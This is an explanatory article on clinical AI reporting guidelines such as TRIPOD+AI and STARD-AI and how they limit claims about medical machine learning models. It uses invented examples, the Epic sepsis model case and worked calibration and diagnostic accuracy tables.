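# Clinical AI reporting guidelines as a precedent for scoping machine learning claims

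## What clinical AI reporting guidelines are, and what it means to scope a claim

Reporting guidelines are checklists of the minimum information that a paper on a given kind of medical study must contain. Medical researchers have been writing them since the 1990s, at first for trials of treatments. Since 2020, several groups have published versions for studies of artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that estimates a patient's risk of a disease, reads a scan or advises a clinician on treatment. Many items concern plain facts, such as which patients the researchers tested the system on, what kind of clinic they tested it in, and which version of the software they ran.

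Such facts determine how useful a result is to anyone else. Read literally, the statement "the model detects disease X" covers every patient, every clinic and every later version of the software. In an invented example, the study behind that statement tested version 2 of the model on eye photographs that nurses took of adults with diabetes at twelve primary care clinics. The model picked out 90 of every 100 patients whom a panel of eye specialists judged to have the disease, while the clinics' usual screening picked out 80. This fuller description of the same result gives the population, setting, version, outcome and comparator (the alternative the researchers compared with the model). A manager at a hospital with sicker patients and different cameras can see from it that the study did not test the model under those conditions.

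The scope of a claim is the population, setting, system version, conditions of use and outcome for which its authors assert it, and to scope a claim is to state these limits.

### The terms of a scoped claim

The target population is the people or cases to which researchers mean their finding to apply. In the invented study, it might be all adults with diabetes in the country. The researchers could not test all of them, so they drew patients from the registers of twelve clinics. Those registers are the sampling frame, the list or set of cases from which the sample came. The target population is usually wider, so the claim depends on an argument that people in the frame resemble people outside it. For example, adults with diabetes who never visit a clinic belong to the target population but had no chance of entering the sample. In *REFORMS*, a checklist for research that uses machine learning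 in any scientific field, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to name both groups and to justify applying findings from the sampling frame to the target population.

Setting means the place and working conditions of a test, including its staff, equipment and workflow. Intended use is the stated purpose of a system, including who operates it, on whom, and at what point in the workflow. A system may be tested in a setting that doesn't match its intended use. For example, a company may intend its software for nurses in primary care but test it in a referral hospital, where trained photographers take the pictures and the patients have more advanced disease.

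"Outcome" has two senses in this literature. In a study of a prediction model, it is the diagnosis or event that the model predicts. Machine learning researchers often call this the label or target value (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). In a trial, it is what the researchers measure to find out whether an intervention had an effect. A model may therefore predict its outcome, such as a disease, very well while a trial finds no change in the outcome that patients care about, such as how many of them lose their sight.

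External evaluation measures a model's performance on data from a different place, time or population than its training data. Many papers call this external validation, which can be confusing because computer scientists usually use "validation data" to mean data held back for tuning a model during development, whereas medical researchers usually mean data used only to judge the finished model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) describes both usages and defines external validation as evaluation on any participants whose data played no part in development. That is a fairly low bar, so readers still have to check how far removed the new data are from the development data. Collins and colleagues use "evaluation" throughout and remark that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model". This is useful for thinking about scope because a model's performance is measured in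 a particular group of people at a particular time, and a good result there does not establish how well it will perform in other groups or at other times.

### Why medicine developed reporting guidelines

Medical journals publish a great deal that readers cannot use. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) reports that about 63,000 new articles were being added each month to PubMed, the main index of the medical literature. It also cites a check of 80 trials and systematic reviews that a journal for general physicians had summarised over one year, 41 of which described the treatment inadequately. A doctor could learn from such a paper that a treatment had worked without learning how to give it to a patient. When details about method are missing, readers cannot judge whether the result is reliable.

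The best-known response is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, where patients are assigned to treatments by chance. It grew out of a 1993 meeting and was published in 1996. Its founders had evidence for at least one of the checklist's requirements. Trials are prone to bias when the staff who enrol patients can find out which treatment the next patient will get, so authors had to report how they had concealed it.

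AI brought many new studies with similar gaps. Collins and colleagues cite a count of at least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic models for covid-19 in the first twelve months of the pandemic. Randomised trials were much rarer. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes a May 2019 search of the US trial registry that found 316 trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. Only two of those seven referred to CONSORT.

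The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research), founded in 2008, keeps track of these checklists and brings together researchers, journal editors, peer reviewers and funders. According to its *what we do and how we are organised*, the network maintains a free online library of guidelines, trains researchers, and helps guideline developers and the journals that adopt guidelines. By 2023 the library held over 500 checklists. Under the definition in the network's *What is a reporting guideline?*, a checklist qualifies only if its developers used an "explicit methodology" and explain how they arrived at the list.

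### How a guideline is made

Moher and colleagues describe that methodology in 18 steps. The developers first check that no existing guideline will do, and review the literature for evidence of what papers leave out and where bias enters. They then usually run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires, each informed by the answers to the last. This allows people to take part who could not all attend one meeting. A smaller group, ideally no more than about 30, then meets to settle the list of items. The developers draft the wording, test it on prospective users and write a longer document that explains each item. Moher and colleagues' cost estimates for a new guideline total about 120,000 Canadian dollars at 2010 prices.

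CONSORT-AI, the extension of CONSORT to trials of AI, shows how a reporting guideline is developed. Liu and colleagues began with 29 candidate items drawn from published trials, an earlier review of AI in medical imaging, and consultation with experts. They invited 169 people to a two-round Delphi survey. In the first round, 103 people scored each item's importance from 1 to 9, and 91 of them took part in the second. The participants also proposed 12 more items. In January 2020, 31 of them met in Birmingham for two days, discussed all 41 items and voted anonymously on each, with 80% needed for inclusion. An item on how researchers handled poor-quality or missing input data failed with 77%. After a long discussion, the group reworded it and voted again, and it passed with 97%. A pilot with 34 people then led only to changes in wording, and the final extension had 14 items.

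The TRIPOD+AI group worked on a larger scale and set a lower threshold for keeping items. It started with 65 candidate items, received 170 replies in one Delphi round and 200 in the next, and carried an item forward if at least 70% of respondents rated it desirable or essential. An item on patient and public involvement got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and the final checklist includes it.

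These votes show what informed people think a paper should contain, not whether reporting an item leads to better research or more careful conclusions. Moher and colleagues write that there is ideally empirical evidence for each item, as there was for concealment in trials, but that such cases are few and more often the group simply agrees that the information matters. Many developers have also done less than the method requires. *Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines*, a systematic review of 60 guidelines published from 2010 onwards, found that 58% drew on a literature review and more than 30% reported no consensus process.

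### Five checklists and the claims they cover

Each clinical AI checklist applies to one kind of study, and each kind of study can support one kind of claim. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, whether they use machine learning or older statistical methods. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025) presents STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It adds to STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist that over 200 biomedical journals have endorsed, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies of a system in live care, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

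| Checklist | Date | Kind of study | Items | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Development or evaluation of a prediction model | 27, with 52 subitems | The model predicts this outcome with this accuracy in this population |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy | 18 new or modified, in addition to the STARD 2015 list | The test finds this condition this often, judged against the best available diagnosis |
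| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use in live care | 27 | Clinicians in this workplace used the system in this way, with these errors and harms |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trial | 14 new, in addition to the 25 of CONSORT 2010 | Patients did better, or no better, when their care included the system |
| REFORMS | 2023 (preprint), 2024 (journal) | Research in any field that uses a model's performance as evidence | 32, in eight modules | Something is true of a population, and the model's performance is the evidence |

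The counts are not comparable. TRIPOD+AI is a complete list that replaces its 2015 predecessor, whereas CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, and trial reports must cover both.

The four medical checklists cover successive stages of a system's development and testing: building a model and measuring how well it predicts, testing its accuracy against the best available diagnosis, early use by some clinicians, and a trial comparing patients treated with and without it. The early clinical stage has its own checklist because a new system and its users are still changing. The IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI* likens this stage to early research on a new surgical operation, because in both, any comparison puts the new method at a disadvantage until the clinical teams have reached their best performance. A large trial at that point would partly measure the staff's inexperience.

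Real projects do not strictly follow this order. One algorithm can fall under both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, because a diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present and may also serve as a test for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, argues that researchers should record from the start how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, without waiting to establish its accuracy. Still, a study's place in this order is a good guide to what its result can support. High accuracy on stored images is weak evidence that nurses can work with the system, and even if it runs smoothly in one clinic, patients may not get better.

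REFORMS falls outside this path. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for what they call ML-based science, which uses a machine learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. In one of their examples, sociologists tried to predict how children's lives would turn out so they could learn how predictable such lives are. That study used the model to support a claim about families, and it involved no patients and no product to adopt. Kapoor and colleagues, 19 researchers from several disciplines, also agreed on the list among themselves, without the large outside survey that the medical groups ran. The EQUATOR library still includes REFORMS.

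### Complete reporting, sound design and a conclusion that fits

Reporting guidelines directly address only how completely a paper reports a study. A complete report can still describe a bad study, or draw a conclusion that a good study does not support. Collins and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI "is not a quality appraisal tool", and they refer readers who want to judge quality to a different tool.

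That instrument is PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025 as a successor to a 2019 version. Its users answer 34 questions, 16 on a model's development and 18 on its evaluation. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors (the information that goes into the model), the outcome and the analysis. Users check, for example, whether the sample was representative and large enough, whether researchers determined the outcome in the same way for everyone, and whether any training data leaked into the test. They use the answers on evaluation to judge the risk of bias, meaning the potential for systematic error, in either direction, in the estimate of how well the model performs in its target population. They judge the quality of the model's development separately, which makes sense because a fair test of a badly built model will correctly show that it performs badly.

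Suppose a team trains and tests its model on data from the same patients, and says so plainly. The team has met the reporting requirement, but the performance figure is still likely to be too high. Readers can notice the problem because the paper says where the test patients came from. They need complete reports to judge a study's design, but systematic reviews have found that papers on prediction models often leave out key details. It is less clear whether guidelines also lead researchers to design better studies. In 2010, Moher and colleagues described the idea that they do as a "growing anecdotal belief" that needed formal research.

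A study can be completely reported and have a low risk of bias, yet still draw a conclusion that doesn't fit its evidence. Suppose this is true of the invented study of eye photographs, whose last paragraph recommends the model for hospitals everywhere. PROBAST+AI comes close to addressing this problem with its applicability rating, in which users judge whether a study's participants, predictors and outcome match their own question or intended use of the model. The hospital manager with the sicker patients could use this rating to decide against using the model. But the rating compares the study with the reader's purpose, and none of the tool's 34 questions is about the study's stated conclusion.

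The checklists contain items on scoping claims. CONSORT requires an interpretation "consistent with results", and TRIPOD+AI requires authors to discuss the study's limitations and what they mean for generalisability. An author can technically satisfy such an item with a careful paragraph near the end of the paper and still overstate the finding in the abstract. Researchers call such overstatement spin, and Moons and colleagues regard it as a systematic problem in studies of prediction models.

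## Prediction models: naming the population, setting and outcome (TRIPOD+AI)

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now or will develop one later. Doctors use these estimates to help decide whom to refer, monitor or treat. TRIPOD+AI is the checklist for papers on such models. TRIPOD stands for "Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis".

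TRIPOD 2015, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI, had 22 items, or 37 counting subitems separately, according to *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*. It dealt mainly with regression models, which researchers can usually publish as an equation. Most machine learning models cannot be reduced to a simple equation, and sometimes readers cannot even tell which patient information they use. Collins and colleagues therefore updated the list to suit both kinds of model, and also added items on fairness and open science. They did not consider large language models, which have had a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, since 2025.

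The 2015 list came with a long explanatory document that included published examples of good reporting. Collins and colleagues promised an updated one, but it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. The EQUATOR Network's library entry for their paper still directs authors to the 2015 document. That document is still useful for the many items that have hardly changed, but less so for fairness, which the 2015 list barely covered. Authors can also use the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), which has 14 pages of bullet points with a brief rationale for each item.

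### The items that limit a claim

Suppose a team at a university hospital builds a model that predicts complications after surgery, and titles its paper "Artificial intelligence accurately predicts surgical complications". Item 1 requires the title to show whether the study develops or evaluates a model, and to name the target population and the outcome. "Development of a model to predict serious complications within 30 days of planned bowel surgery in adults" would satisfy it. The original title could lead readers to think the study tested a finished model for surgery in general, when it was a first attempt at building one for bowel surgery. Even with the second title, the patients studied may be a much narrower group than the target population it names.

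In the introduction, authors describe the target population more fully, along with the model's intended purpose, its users and its place in a patient's care (item 3b). Without these details, a model can seem useful for decisions that are made before its predictions are available. If the surgical model uses measurements taken during the operation, it may help nurses decide whom to watch closely afterwards, but it cannot help a patient decide whether to have the operation.

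In the methods section, authors must describe where their data came from, why they chose those data and how representative they are (item 5a). Readers can then see when a claim about patients in general rests on records the team already had. Collins and colleagues warn that if the evaluation data do not represent the target population, accuracy estimates for particular groups of patients could be biased and misleading. Authors must also report the type of setting, the number and location of centres (item 6a) and the eligibility criteria (item 6b). If a study used one specialist centre and excluded emergency operations, readers can tell that a conclusion about "hospitals" or "surgical patients" is too broad.

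"Complication" could mean a death, a second operation or a billing code, and a model may predict one of these much better than another. Under item 8a, authors define the outcome, explain why they chose it and how and when they assessed it, and give the time horizon (the period the prediction covers). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of 27 studies of models that predict delirium. Researchers had identified delirium in at least ten ways, from structured interviews to ward nurses' observations and old patient charts, so the rate of delirium varied widely and two of the models could predict different things under the same name.

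If another team later tests the surgical model on new patients, they must identify any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors (item 16). They must also compare the distribution of the important predictors and the outcome in the two datasets (item 20c), because hospitals with the same eligibility criteria can have quite different patients. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, mean age in the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. These two items help readers judge what "externally validated" means in a given paper, since authors may use the phrase for a test on next year's patients from the same ward or on patients from another continent.

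The results must include performance estimates with confidence intervals, both overall and for key subgroups (item 23a). A wide interval shows that an impressive figure comes from too few patients to be reliable. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that an external evaluation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, so a test of the surgical model with 15 complications would be far too small. Subgroup estimates matter because a model can perform well on average but poorly in, say, patients over 80.

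Item 23b covers variation in model performance between hospitals or countries. A single pooled figure can support a claim that the model works "across sites" even if it fails badly at one of them. However, authors need to report this variation only "if examined", so a team that never compared its hospitals can omit it and still comply.

The items on the discussion section are less exact. Authors give an overall interpretation (item 25) and discuss the study's limitations and how these affect generalisability (item 26). Both can expose a conclusion that ignores the study's weaknesses, but only if authors are candid about them. In a development study, authors also explain how users should handle poor or missing input data (item 27a), and whether users have to interact with the model and what expertise they need (item 27b). These details weaken any suggestion that the model is ready for use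 anywhere. If a trained nurse has to enter 20 measurements for each patient, the model will not help a small hospital without one. In every type of study, authors set out the next steps for research on applicability and generalisability (item 27c), which makes it harder to present a first study as conclusive.

Many people read only the abstract, which has its own 13-item checklist, TRIPOD+AI for Abstracts. It covers the setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and performance with confidence intervals. It does not cover limitations, performance in subgroups or differences between the development and evaluation data, and its only item on the conclusion is "Give an overall interpretation of the main results". An abstract can therefore meet the whole checklist and still recommend the model to everyone. In practice, few abstracts meet the whole checklist. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the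 Reporting Quality* checked 522 abstracts on orthopaedic surgery against four of the items, and none met all four.

### Good ranking with the wrong risks

Performance has two main parts, and a model can do well on one while failing on the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the c statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The c statistic is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a complication than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

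Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will have the complication. The observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted, is a simple check on the average.

Suppose the surgical model performed well at the university hospital, where 16% of patients had a serious complication. A second team tests it on 1,000 patients at several regional hospitals. The model again predicts an average risk of 16%, but only 8% of these patients have a complication.

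| Risk group | Patients | Predicted risk | Expected complications | Observed complications | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 4% | 16 | 8 | 2% |
| Middle | 400 | 15% | 60 | 30 | 7.5% |
| High | 200 | 42% | 84 | 42 | 21% |
| All | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 80 | 8% |

The observed-to-expected ratio is 80 divided by 160, or 0.5. The model predicts twice the observed risk in each group, but it ranks the groups correctly, since the high-risk group has the highest rate of complications and the low-risk group has the lowest. If all patients in a group receive the same prediction, the c statistic is 0.74. Halving every prediction would correct the risks but leave the c statistic unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the patients. A team that calculates only the c statistic will therefore not detect that the predicted risks are too high.

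The error matters if doctors act on the risk itself. Suppose they give a preventive drug with unpleasant side effects to everyone whose risk is above 10%. If they use the model's predictions, they will treat 600 patients, although only the 200 in the high-risk group had an observed risk above 10%.

Item 23a would reveal the error directly if authors included calibration among their performance estimates, but the checklist does not strictly require this. Item 12e requires authors to specify the measures they used and lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples. Authors could therefore satisfy both items by naming the c statistic and reporting it with a confidence interval.

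A careful reader would still have grounds for suspicion, because the comparison with the development data (item 20c) would show the 8% complication rate beside the original 16%. If the patients' ages, diseases and other predictors were similar in both groups, the model must have predicted about 16% again, and something other than these predictors must explain the difference. Item 16 might show the cause, such as a narrower definition of "complication" at the regional hospitals. If the 8% were an average of some hospitals near 16% and others near 3%, results by site (item 23b) would show it. If the team recalibrated the model by lowering its predictions, they would have to describe this (item 12f) and report the updated model and its performance (item 24).

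EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, an observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.37. The c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

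### The argument against calling a model "validated"

Collins and colleagues took their remark about validated models from the title of Van Calster and colleagues' paper. The word "validated" suggests that a model has passed a test once and for all. Readers may even wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no evaluation can justify the label, because a model's performance depends on the patients, how staff take measurements and when the test takes place.

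Models rank patients less accurately when the patients are more alike. Researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to be fairly uniform. The median c statistic was 0.64, down from 0.76 in the models' development data. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall occurred because the trial participants were more alike.

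Measurement varies between hospitals because they use different scanners and laboratory kits, and because some predictors depend on a clinician's judgement. In one study, a deep learning model trained to predict hip fractures from X-rays reached a c statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on characteristics such as age, sex and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, which is close to chance, when they also matched on hospital details such as the make of scanner and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from how the hospitals handled their patients, so a hospital with different equipment and practices could not rely on it. More careful measurement can also make predictions worse if the model was trained on less careful measurements.

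Populations and treatments also change over time, as the EuroSCORE figures show. Using a model can even change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk with an effective treatment, fewer of those patients will have the event, and the model will appear to have overestimated the risk.

Hardly any medical finding comes with a guarantee for the next hospital, and Van Calster and colleagues object only to calling a model "validated" without qualification. Good results in tens of varied locations with recent data would reassure them, but they still wouldn't consider those results a guarantee. They want more evaluation studies, and they recommend testing a model at many sites to learn how much its performance varies, testing it again locally before use, and monitoring it afterwards. They also question the rule at some journals that a paper on a new model must include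 an external validation, because authors may then report the one setting where the model did well.

TRIPOD+AI reasonably leaves open how much variation a hospital should tolerate, because the answer depends on the decision at stake. The second team in the surgical example would help other hospitals much more if, instead of calling the model "validated", it wrote that the model had a c statistic of 0.74 and predicted twice as many complications as occurred among 1,000 adults having planned bowel surgery at regional hospitals.

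### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns staff before the condition is obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

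In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a retrospective external evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63 and found that the model was poorly calibrated. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

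Much of the gap came from the definition of the outcome. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of the US government's health agencies, and disregarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two groups defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic's figure therefore supported a claim about sepsis that clinicians had recognised, but hospitals were buying the model for early warning.

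A TRIPOD+AI report would have stated both the outcome definition (item 8a) and the model's intended purpose (item 3b), so a buyer could have seen that they did not match. Epic's information sheet did not have to follow any such checklist, although Collins and colleagues consider TRIPOD+AI relevant to documents that accompany software as well as to journal articles.

The Michigan figure is limited because it comes from one academic health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations of the same model with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) link both extremes to study design. The 0.83 came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the 0.47 came from one that counted only predictions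 made before treatment began.

Epic released a second version in 2022, a different kind of model that combines many decision trees and can learn from each hospital's past records. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a spokesperson responded to criticism by saying the published study did not reflect the updated model's performance.

Later evidence partly supports the company. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site.

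Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, and their paper makes the limits of the result easy to find. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital cannot just copy its neighbour's setting. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. The accuracy figures therefore exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also already live during the test, and the researchers acknowledge that an alert may have led staff to order more of the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. They conclude that hospitals should check the model locally, which fits their findings.

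Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US, and scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance. A company or researcher free to choose the definition afterwards could report any of these figures, which is a strong argument for item 8a. At every threshold, alerts were most often correct under the training definition, although the AUROC was highest under the quality-reporting one. The model's calibration was still relatively poor.

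By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2021 findings therefore remain relevant to many hospitals, but they do not describe the second version. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each tuned that version on their own patients, so its performance without tuning remains unknown. A figure for "the Epic sepsis model" should therefore be quoted with the version and, for the second, the hospital that tuned it. Under TRIPOD+AI, evaluators must describe how they calculated a model's predictions (item 12g), but no item specifically covers the version number.

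## Diagnostic tests: accuracy against a reference standard (STARD-AI)

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often a test correctly shows whether a patient has a condition. An AI test might read a scan, an eye photograph or a slide of tissue and return "disease" or "no disease". Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI, the checklist for papers on such tests, in September 2025. It extends STARD 2015 (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which covers medical tests of every kind.

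### How an accuracy study works

To measure a diagnostic test's accuracy, researchers give it to a group of patients, ideally people like those for whom doctors would order it. The test under study is called the index test. The researchers also find out who has the condition using the reference standard, the best available method for doing so. For a suspected tumour, this is often histopathology, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. The index test and the reference standard should be done close together, because a disease can progress or respond to treatment in between.

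Many AI tests produce a score, so researchers choose a threshold above which a result counts as positive. A lower threshold detects more of the people who are ill but also produces more false positives. The researchers then compare the test's results with those of the reference standard in a two-by-two table.

De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, tested ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 90 growths on the surface of the eye. They gave it images and specialists' notes and told it to choose one of five diagnoses, two cancerous or precancerous and three benign. The model picked a category outright, so there was no threshold to set. Histopathology was the reference standard.

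| Model's answer | Cancer or precancer on histopathology | Benign on histopathology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or precancer | 33 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 45 |
| Benign | 7 (false negatives) | 38 (true negatives) | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Four common measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 33 ÷ 40 = 82.5%.
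- Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 38 ÷ 50 = 76%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 33 ÷ 45 = 73.3%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false negatives) = 38 ÷ 45 = 84.4%.

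In the invented study of eye photographs from the introduction, the model identified 90 of every 100 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 90%. Sensitivity alone is of little use to the hospital manager, because a model that flagged every patient would score 100%. STARD-AI therefore requires the full table of the model's results against the reference standard (item 30), and accuracy estimates with a measure of their precision (item 31). De Luca and colleagues' study included only 40 cancerous or precancerous growths, so its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 68% to 91%.

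### What a positive result means when the disease is rare

Doctors and patients who have a result usually want to know the positive predictive value, because it helps them decide whether to believe the result. This value depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the condition. Suppose the invented eye model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

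| | Half the patients are ill | 5% of the patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 50 |
| True positives | 450 | 45 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| Positive results that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
| Negative results that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 855 of 860 (99%) |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both clinics. In the second, however, 950 healthy patients produce 95 false alarms, which outnumber the 45 true positives. The general formula is:

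Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A predictive value therefore applies only to places with a similar prevalence. De Luca and colleagues deliberately included many cancerous and precancerous growths, which made up 44% of their sample, and they acknowledge that prevalence may differ in general practice. If these made up 5% of the growths at an ordinary eye clinic, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall from 73% to about 15%.

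Researchers sometimes fix the prevalence in their sample. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* describes a test for telling two kinds of liver cancer apart, which the researchers tried on 25 patients with each kind. Their paper includes a statement of compliance with STARD-AI and lists predictive values among its measures. Those values apply to a clinic that sees the two cancers in equal numbers.

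### Why sensitivity and specificity change as well

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) calls it well established that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties". The hospital manager therefore can't count on getting the right answer by putting them into the formula with the hospital's own prevalence. Some introductions to the subject encourage this approach. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls the two measures "inherently stable" for all intents and purposes, though it acknowledges that they may vary in practice.

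The evidence favours Bossuyt and colleagues. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Most diseases range from barely present to advanced, and every test has some error. People close to the line between ill and healthy are the most likely to be misclassified. A study that compares patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers has few people near that line, so the test looks better than it would in ordinary use. This difference in performance is called the spectrum effect. The paper suggests, for example, that a pregnancy test would do better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only a few days pregnant.

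A test's sensitivity can vary widely with the severity of disease in the patients studied. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016), which explains each item of the 2015 list, describes a study of exercise tests for coronary artery disease. Sensitivity was 39% in patients with one diseased vessel, 58% in those with two and 77% in those with three. A single overall sensitivity is an average of these figures, weighted by the number of patients in each group. A clinic that mostly sees patients with one diseased vessel should expect a sensitivity nearer 39%.

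Specificity similarly depends on which people without the disease are tested. If they have other conditions that resemble it, the test will produce more false positives.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a family doctor has two reports on a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. The first report compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Adjusting for the 10% prevalence corrects only part of the error, because a positive result would still appear to be right 78% of the time using the first report's figures, compared with 50% using the second's.

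How often this matters is less clear. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Some tests may therefore transfer fairly well, but a reader cannot tell which without a description of the patients. STARD-AI keeps the two STARD 2015 items that matter most here, which cover the severity of disease in patients who have it (item 26a) and the alternative diagnoses in those who do not (item 26b).

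AI studies are especially prone to this problem because many reuse stored images. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* notes that companies' own datasets may contain more cases of obvious disease than a screening programme would see, or images taken under better conditions.

### What STARD-AI added

In *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) explained why the 2015 STARD checklist was no longer enough. Papers on AI tests were often unclear about how researchers had prepared the data, built the model and used outside datasets.

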